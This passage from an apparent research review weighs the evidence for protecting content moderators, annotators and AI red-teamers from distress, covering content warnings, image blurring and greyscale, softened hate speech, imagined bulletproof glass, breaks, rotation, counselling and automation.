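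Direct evidence from red-teamers is limited and mixed. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that participants in Anthropic's early project felt positive about their tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' workshops, moral injury was among the problems participants endorsed least, but only one of the 14 participants described themselves as an AI tester. Moral injury in red-teamers remains plausible, and Gillespie and colleagues say there is little empirical research on the work's psychological effects.

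### What a warning could add for red-teamers

A warning can't do much about guilt, because the red-teamer feels guilty about something they chose to write. It could help more before they accept the work, if it describes what they will have to do as well as what they will see. Someone might accept a task with the warning "you will see sexual content involving coercion" but refuse one with the warning "you will write messages as a sex trafficker."

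Warnings could also help when the output is worse than the red-teamer expected. Some tests involve ordinary users, such as a person with a history of an eating disorder who asks for dieting advice, and the model may give a dangerous reply without obvious provocation. The organisers of the 2023 DEFCON event anticipated that unexpected outputs might upset volunteers. Software could check each output before displaying it and cover the worst ones with a short description. This should matter more for images and video, which people can take in before they can look away.

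Red-teamers who run ready-made prompts have less reason to feel responsible than colleagues who write their own attacks, but they also know less about what is coming. This makes their position closer to an annotator's, so item-level warnings would probably be more useful to them than to those colleagues. A team that adopts ready-made prompts to reduce guilt could easily add a description to each one.

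Other people also see the results. An engineer who opens a transcript to fix a fault, or an annotator who rates it, didn't write the prompt and may not know what the transcript contains. In an office, people may see the material without opening the file. One worker told Zhang and colleagues about walking past coworkers' screens and being shocked by what was on them. A warning at the top of each transcript would help people who open it, but protecting passers-by requires a privacy screen or a different seating plan.

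Pendse and colleagues describe a fuller kind of preparation used by photographers and journalists who cover conflict. Before starting, they talk to someone who has seen similar material, find out what it looks and sounds like, and imagine themselves coping well. A red-team leader could arrange this before a project on child abuse or torture. This preparation combines a detailed warning with a plan for handling the material, which most warnings tested in experiments lacked.

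### Tests on people who do the work

A limited search found no randomised tests of content warnings on working annotators, moderators or red-teamers. Researchers may have published one that the search missed, and companies may have run tests without publishing them. Several of the warning experiments used Mechanical Turk workers, but as participants who read stories or looked at pictures, not as paid labellers working through a long queue.

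The closest experiments test changes to the task other than warnings, so they can't show whether a warning would have helped. *HateBuffer* (2025) examines software that modifies hate speech before people moderate it, and *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* tests blurred and greyscale images in a simulation with volunteers.

Some of the obstacles to measuring illness among reviewers are practical. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) points out that reviewers are spread across many languages and countries, and that many live where there are few mental health professionals. To measure illness properly, researchers would need clinicians who speak the reviewers' languages.

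A trial of content warnings should still be possible, because researchers have already tested another intervention on professional moderators. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* reports an experiment on whether moderators come to believe false claims they see repeatedly, and whether a prompt to think about accuracy reduces this.

Leaving a control group ignorant of what the job involves would be unethical, but researchers could tell everyone at the start and then randomly assign some people to item-level flags and others to a single notice for the same queue. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, they would need about 100 people in each group, fewer than TaskUs followed in total. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take nearly 400 in each group. Either trial would have to run for months to show whether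 small effects accumulate.

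## Other protections tested on review tasks

Blurring images, softening text and using mental techniques have mostly done little to reduce distress in people who review disturbing material, even when people believed these measures helped. Peer support, counselling and limits on exposure may do more, but nearly all the evidence for them comes from surveys.

### A laboratory version of moderation

Psychologists at Flinders University in Australia built a moderation simulation, which Lewitzka and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, and few had worked as moderators. Participants first read about the job and studied a set of rules based on Facebook's. They then answered six practice questions, and anyone who got more than two wrong couldn't continue. The rest rated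 their current mood and anxiety.

Next, they decide whether each of 32 images breaks a rule and, if so, which one, such as the rule against torture or self-injury. Fourteen images clearly break a rule. Ten are disturbing but debatable, such as a knife held to someone's neck with no visible wound. Five could look bad at first but are harmless, such as a soldier on a stretcher with no visible injuries, and three are neutral.

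Participants then rate their mood and anxiety again. They record any intrusions while reading science articles for five minutes, then rate how vivid or distressing these were. The session takes about 35 minutes.

Fourteen real moderators reviewed the simulation for the researchers and said it accurately reflected their role. In a separate survey, moderators from various platforms tended to agree that the decisions resembled their own. Moderators therefore recognise the task, but their opinions don't show that it affects people as the job does. Unlike the simulation, the job often gives moderators less than 30 seconds per item and a 98% accuracy target, and it exposes them to videos and illegal material.

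Reviewing disturbing material does upset people, so there is distress for a protection to reduce. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026, *No Evidence of Protection*) found that average anxiety rose from 9.3 to 14.3 on a scale from 6 to 24. Negative mood rose from 12.4 to 17.6 on a scale from 10 to 50, still below the averages of 20 to 23 after Sanson and Garry's harsher films.

All participants in Lewitzka and colleagues' experiments received a consent form with a warning that the images might be distressing. The results therefore show the effect of adding a protection to a warning, but not how a protection alone compares with a warning.

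### Blurred and greyscale images

Meta lets its moderators blur images or view them in greyscale. Both options could plausibly help, because colour tends to make images more emotionally arousing and blur can hide wounds and faces. In their first experiment, Lewitzka and colleagues randomly assigned 309 people to view images in greyscale, blurred or unmodified.

Mood and anxiety worsened by about the same amount in all three groups. The results were 17 to 25 times as likely if modifying the images made no difference as if it made one, under the researchers' standard assumptions about how large a real effect might be. The number of intrusions didn't differ significantly either, though that estimate was less precise. People who saw blurred images had about 42% more intrusions than those who saw the originals, with an interval from 6% fewer to 112% more.

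People who saw blurred images said they put a lot of effort into imagining the hidden details. This might explain why blur didn't help, since someone who sees a blurred figure on the ground may picture a corpse even if the person is asleep. But the experiment didn't vary how much people imagined, so this explanation is a guess.

Real moderators can choose whether to modify an image, so the second experiment let 365 people choose how images would appear throughout the task. Most (255) chose unmodified images, while 59 chose greyscale and 51 chose blur. About half of those who chose unmodified images said they wanted to make accurate decisions.

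| People who chose modified images, compared with those who didn't | d | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rise in negative mood | −0.18 | −0.40 to 0.04 |
| Fall in positive mood | 0.00 | −0.22 to 0.22 |
| Rise in anxiety | −0.03 | −0.25 to 0.19 |
| Number of intrusions | −0.03 | −0.25 to 0.20 |

The evidence against a benefit is weakest for negative mood, because the interval includes a moderate improvement. People who chose modified images also rated their intrusions as more distressing (d = 0.31). Lewitzka and colleagues suggest that more sensitive people chose the modified images. If so, they might have felt even worse after seeing the originals, and the second experiment can't rule this out. The first experiment avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the formats at random.

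About two-thirds of those who chose greyscale said it made the images less upsetting, yet their anxiety rose about as much as other people's. An employer who relied only on staff feedback could easily conclude that greyscale worked.

Modification seemed to have little effect on accuracy. Each group correctly flagged an average of 13.4 to 13.7 of the 14 clear violations. But a large effect wouldn't show up in this comparison, because the researchers excluded anyone who got more than three of these images wrong. If people couldn't identify an image when it was blurred, the researchers had also replaced it or reduced the blur. An employer who blurred a whole queue automatically couldn't make these adjustments.

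### Imagining bulletproof glass

Some guides suggest that journalists imagine bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen. One editor Dubberley and colleagues interviewed gave similar advice. McDonough and colleagues were the first to test it, in their experiment on 202 people. They told half the participants to imagine a thick pane in front of each image. Those participants described what the glass would look like on their desk and received three reminders during the task.

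Imagining the glass made no clear difference to mood, anxiety or the number of intrusions. Anxiety rose from 9.4 to 14.2 among people who imagined the glass and from 9.1 to 14.3 among those who didn't. The two groups averaged 9.4 and 9.9 intrusions, respectively.

However, people who imagined the glass rated their intrusions as less vivid (d = 0.55), less unwanted (d = 0.49) and less intrusive (d = 0.39). The first two differences would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for testing eight ratings. All eight ratings favoured the glass, including distress about the intrusions, although the difference in distress wasn't statistically significant (d = 0.30, interval −0.02 to 0.63).

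McDonough and colleagues conclude that nobody should recommend the technique to moderators. That seems reasonable for now, but the title *No Evidence of Protection* is a little too strong. In Gauthier and colleagues' survey of moderators, symptoms were more closely linked to distress about intrusions than to the number of intrusions. A technique that made intrusions less distressing could therefore be useful even if it didn't prevent them. Researchers would need to repeat the result and follow people for longer than five minutes.

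The experiment is also a poor test of emotional distancing in general, since imagining the glass didn't make people feel further from the images, possibly because they already felt safe behind a computer screen. McDonough and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 100 studies in which distancing reduced emotional reactions by about half a standard deviation. People who imagine an image receding, or who have practised thinking about it differently, may benefit more.

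The 40 people who said the glass had helped became more anxious during the task than the 60 who said it hadn't (increases of 6.2 versus 3.7 points). Those who said it had helped may have been more sensitive to the images and more eager to believe in a protection. This was an exploratory comparison of small groups, so it doesn't show that believing in the technique is harmful.

### Whether making decisions adds to the harm

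Reviewers have to think about what an image means, which might make them remember it better. *The role of decision making in the negative impact of content moderation* (Lewitzka, Bridgland and Takarangi, 2026) reports three experiments on this, with 221 to 225 people in each. In the first two, some people judged the content of the images and others judged the composition. In the third, the comparison group only looked at the images.

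People who judged content were no worse off in any of the three experiments. In the first, they had fewer intrusions than people who judged composition, and they found those intrusions less unwanted and less intense. There was no difference in the second. In the third, negative mood worsened more among people who only looked than among people who judged content.

The benefits of making moderation decisions varied between experiments, so the results don't establish that making decisions protects people. But they give little reason to think that experiments on warnings, in which participants usually just look at images, understate the harm by leaving out moderation decisions.

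### Why some image experiments found benefits

In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) gave some Mechanical Turk workers more control over blur. Each worker classified nine images as sexual, graphic or safe. Some saw the originals and some saw a fixed medium or strong blur. Others could adjust a strong blur with a slider, click to clear part of the image permanently, or hover over an area to clear it temporarily.

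Fixed blur reduced accuracy by about 12 percentage points when medium and 27 points when strong, compared with the original images. Each of the three adjustable versions took about as long as the originals and came within 5 points of their accuracy, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Unlike Lewitzka and colleagues, Das and colleagues didn't adjust each image to keep it recognisable, which may explain why blur reduced accuracy only in their experiment.

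Workers with the slider reported more positive mood than workers who saw the originals. Those who could hover expected the work to be less exhausting. For example, 18% agreed that they would feel emotionally drained by it, compared with 40% of those who saw the originals. These percentages fit counts of only 7 out of 38 people and 12 out of 30, and the question was about a job they didn't have. Das and colleagues recommend the hover version, but their results are better evidence that it preserves accuracy than that it protects health.

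The method of control also mattered. About half the workers who had to click expected to feel emotionally drained, possibly because they had to click so often. An annotation tool that adds effort to every item could itself cause stress.

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tested modified images on Google moderators working in a real review queue (*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, 2019). The moderators reviewed original images for two weeks, then switched to greyscale (76 people) or blurred images (37 people) for another two. Their positive mood improved with greyscale images but worsened with blurred ones, which they found frustrating.

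This is the most realistic of the image experiments, but everyone saw the original images first. The moderators may have expected the new format to help, or the second fortnight may have been easier for another reason. In Lewitzka and colleagues' first experiment, each participant saw only one format and couldn't compare it with another, so that experiment better separates the effect of greyscale from the effect of expecting it to help.

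The benefits in these experiments were mostly improvements in positive mood, so the results conflict less than they first seem to. None of the experiments found a clear reduction in negative mood.

| Format | Participants | Positive mood | Negative mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned blur or greyscale (Lewitzka and colleagues) | 309 crowdworkers | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Chosen blur or greyscale (Lewitzka and colleagues) | 365 crowdworkers | No clear effect | No clear effect |
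| Blur with a slider (Das and colleagues) | Crowdworkers | Better | No clear effect |
| Greyscale in a live queue (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan) | 76 moderators | Better | No clear effect |
| Blur in a live queue (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan) | 37 moderators | Worse | No clear effect |

Control over each image might explain why the slider improved positive mood while a single choice for the whole task did not. But control isn't the whole explanation, because according to Das and colleagues, the Google moderators could also reveal a blurred image by hovering over it, and they still disliked the blur. Having to reveal each image may seem helpful for nine images but become irritating over two weeks.

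### Softening hate speech

Text needs a different kind of modification because its meaning causes the harm. *HateBuffer* hides the group that a comment attacks and replaces offensive phrases with milder ones. The researchers divided 80 people into four groups of 20 and asked them to moderate 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. One group saw the original comments, one saw them with the target hidden, one saw them with milder wording, and one saw both changes but could click to reveal the original words.

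People who used the modified versions rated the hateful comments as less severe, at about 3.6 out of 5 compared with 3.9 for the originals. But their mood worsened about as much. On a scale of emotional balance from −24 to 24, the average fell by about 10 points in the group that saw the originals and by 8 to 11 points in the others. Fatigue didn't differ significantly between the groups either. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect, so it doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

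Accuracy was similar in all four groups, at 75% to 80%. The slight increase reported in the paper's abstract in the share of hate speech that people caught wasn't statistically significant. The two groups that saw milder wording took about 40% longer. A company could lower its quota to allow for the delay, but if it didn't, the tool would add to the pressure on workers.

In interviews, several participants said they valued being able to prepare before revealing the original words. In this respect, the button works much like an item-level warning. But only 35% of the people who had the button thought it protected their well-being, while 55% disagreed. By comparison, 75% of the people who saw only milder wording said it protected them.

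Some participants also felt the changes stopped them from absorbing the commenters' prejudices. One person who read the originals began to wonder whether some baseball players had really done something wrong. Mood and fatigue scales wouldn't measure a benefit like this, but the experiment didn't test whether anyone's opinions changed.

### Positive images and cartoon filters

Another idea is to show people something pleasant between disturbing items. *HateBuffer* describes a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which people annotated videos of car accidents. Those who watched landscapes or baby animals during breaks had fewer negative emotions. The researchers also tested filters on the videos, and participants thought a cartoon effect reduced their negative emotions. But the experiments with greyscale and milder wording suggest that a protection people find helpful may not improve their mood.

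*Awe versus aww* (Cook, Cai and Wohn, 2022) tested the effect of showing moderators images of baby animals or impressive landscapes during breaks. More than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented text posts, and some saw the images. McDonough and colleagues report that the images increased stress and emotional distress.

Cook and colleagues suggest that the accumulated effect of the work outweighed any benefit from the pictures. People who had moderated for longer reacted more negatively, which fits this explanation. Compassion fatigue, a reduced ability to care about others after long exposure to suffering, might also change how moderators respond to pictures meant to make them feel tender. But longer-serving moderators may differ in other ways, so their experience may not be the reason they reacted more negatively.

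The two studies also used different material, with videos of accidents in one and text about racism, sexism and threats in the other. It is too early to say that pleasant breaks harm experienced moderators in general. Still, employers shouldn't assume that breaks that cheer up newcomers will help people who have done the work for years. They could let workers choose how to spend their breaks.

### Less exposure and rotation

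Surveys of moderators support reducing exposure more strongly than any experiment does. At the company Spence and DeMarco surveyed, people who saw distressing material every day scored about 9 points (three-quarters of a standard deviation) higher on a scale of secondary trauma than those who saw it less than once a month. The difference between people who saw it daily and those who saw it weekly or monthly was almost as large.

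These are correlations, and none of the Flinders experiments above varied the number of images. Researchers could easily assign people to judge 16 or 32 images and compare their distress, though that would measure the effect of only one session. To learn whether shorter hours prevent illness, an employer would have to introduce them in some teams first and follow everyone for months.

Rotation spreads exposure across a team but doesn't reduce the total, because someone still has to review the material. Suppose two people in a team of ten review a violent queue every day, while the others rarely see distressing content. If all ten took one day a week instead, two people would have much less exposure and eight would have more.

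In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators with daily exposure scored 4.49 points higher on the distress scale than those with weekly or monthly exposure, and 4.68 points higher than those with less. If exposure caused all of these differences, rotation would lower the team's average distress score by about 0.7 points. Scores would fall by about 4.5 points for the two heavily exposed people and rise by about 0.2 points for the other eight. These figures make rotation look worthwhile, but the survey can't establish that exposure caused the differences. Some of the eight might also have good reasons to avoid violent material.

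Spence and DeMarco recommend rotating types of content and making breaks compulsory, but they didn't test either in their survey. In Zhang and colleagues' survey of content workers, longer stretches without a break were associated with worse sleep. This gives some support for breaks, but doesn't show how long or frequent they should be.

### Counselling, training and peer support

About two-thirds of the moderators Spence and DeMarco surveyed used their company's well-being service. Those who did had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but their general distress and well-being did not differ significantly from those of other moderators. The link with secondary trauma was no longer significant after a standard correction for testing three outcomes. An earlier survey of moderators found no link between service use and any of these measures.

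People who feel worse have more reason to see a counsellor, so this finding could hide a real benefit of counselling. Among the moderators, 61% said the service made them feel heard or valued, and 40% thought it improved their mental health. Feeling valued at work is a benefit even if symptoms don't improve.

Almost a third of the moderators had at least some concern about confidentiality, and they had more distress and secondary trauma than the rest. The concern may not be the cause, since distress may make people less trusting. Confidential counselling is still a sensible precaution, because people are unlikely to speak freely to someone who might report to their manager.

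TaskUs provides resilience training to all its moderators without waiting for them to ask for help. They attend sessions during paid time to practise skills such as calming the nervous system and using imagination. In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio and colleagues report attendance of 80% to 90%. On a scale from 10 to 50, average secondary traumatic stress was 21.1 in the first three months of employment and 21.2 after 11 to 16 months. Burnout increased by about 1.2 points among those who stayed in the study.

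Only 131 of the 311 moderators provided data at the final stage, and they had started with less secondary trauma. Their first scores averaged 20.2, while the published averages imply 21.8 for the other 180. The researchers couldn't tell whether those 180 had left the company, hadn't yet worked there long enough or had chosen not to answer. The results may therefore miss people who got worse and quit.

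Savio and colleagues, who work for TaskUs, argue that denying training to a comparison group would be unethical. They suggest comparing different programmes or amounts of training instead. This would be a good compromise, because every worker would get support and researchers could still find out which parts help.

The evidence for peer support is weaker and comes mainly from correlations in Spence and colleagues' 2024 survey. Peer support also depends on people being free to talk, and Pendse and colleagues point out that many moderators work under non-disclosure agreements. Employers of moderators and red-teamers could exempt conversations with colleagues, counsellors and doctors from such agreements.

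Pendse and colleagues also describe how moderators try to keep an emotional distance from what they see at work while preserving normal reactions to distressing events in the rest of their lives. Red-teamers could adopt the same balance. Peer support might help people notice when they are losing it, which is a reason to test peer support but not evidence that it works.

### Automation

Software that handles an item without human review spares people from seeing it, which needs no experiment to show. How much this protects reviewers depends on how many items the software can handle and what remains for people.

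In the most recent moderation figures, human moderators still handled 99.75% of the more than 2 million hate speech posts that X reported removing in 2024, according to *HateBuffer*. These figures describe one platform's practice two years ago, so they don't show how much of the work current AI models could automate. Spence and DeMarco also point out that filtering offers limited protection if people must still check whatever the software flags.

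Software that filters out most disturbing items can still leave each worker seeing more of them if quotas stay the same. Suppose a moderator reviews 1,000 items a day, of which 50 are disturbing. Software then handles 40 of the disturbing items and 800 of the harmless ones, which leaves 160 items, 10 of them disturbing. If the moderator must still review 1,000 items a day, drawn from what the software leaves, about 63 of them will be disturbing.

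| Items each moderator reviews per day | Disturbing items |
|---|---:|
| 1,000 before automation | 50 |
| 160 after automation | 10 |
| 1,000 after automation | 62.5 |

Total human exposure falls by 80% in this example. But if the company lays off most of its moderators and gives each one who stays 1,000 of the remaining items, each of them sees more disturbing material than before. A limit on disturbing items per person would prevent this.

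Automation can also move the exposure from moderators to annotators. Das and colleagues note that people must label examples before developers can train a classifier. This can still be worthwhile if a few thousand labels spare people from millions of reviews. The annotators need the same limits and support, because they see the material in a more concentrated form.

### Evidence for each protection

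| Protection | Best evidence | Tested on workers? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed blur or greyscale | Randomised simulation with 309 people found no reduction in distress | Yes, at Google, without a comparison group; only positive mood changed |
| Blur the worker controls | Small experiment found better positive mood or less expected exhaustion, with little loss of accuracy | On crowdworkers, for nine images each |
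| Milder wording of hate speech | Experiment with 80 people found lower ratings of severity but no better mood | No, though 11 participants had moderated before |
| Imagining bulletproof glass | Randomised simulation with 202 people found no change in mood or anxiety, but less vivid intrusions | No |
| Pleasant images during breaks | Mixed results; stress increased in the study of experienced moderators | Yes, with invented posts |
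| Less exposure | Surveys link daily exposure to more distress | Surveys only |
| Rotation and compulsory breaks | Recommendations; one survey links long stretches without a break to worse sleep | Surveys only, and only for breaks |
| Resilience training | Secondary trauma stayed stable among TaskUs moderators | Yes, without a comparison group |
| Counselling | Survey links use to less secondary trauma, but not less distress | Surveys only |
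| Peer support | Survey results suggest that supportive colleagues help | Surveys only |
| Automation | Prevents exposure to every item that people no longer review | No test of its effect on the remaining workers' health |
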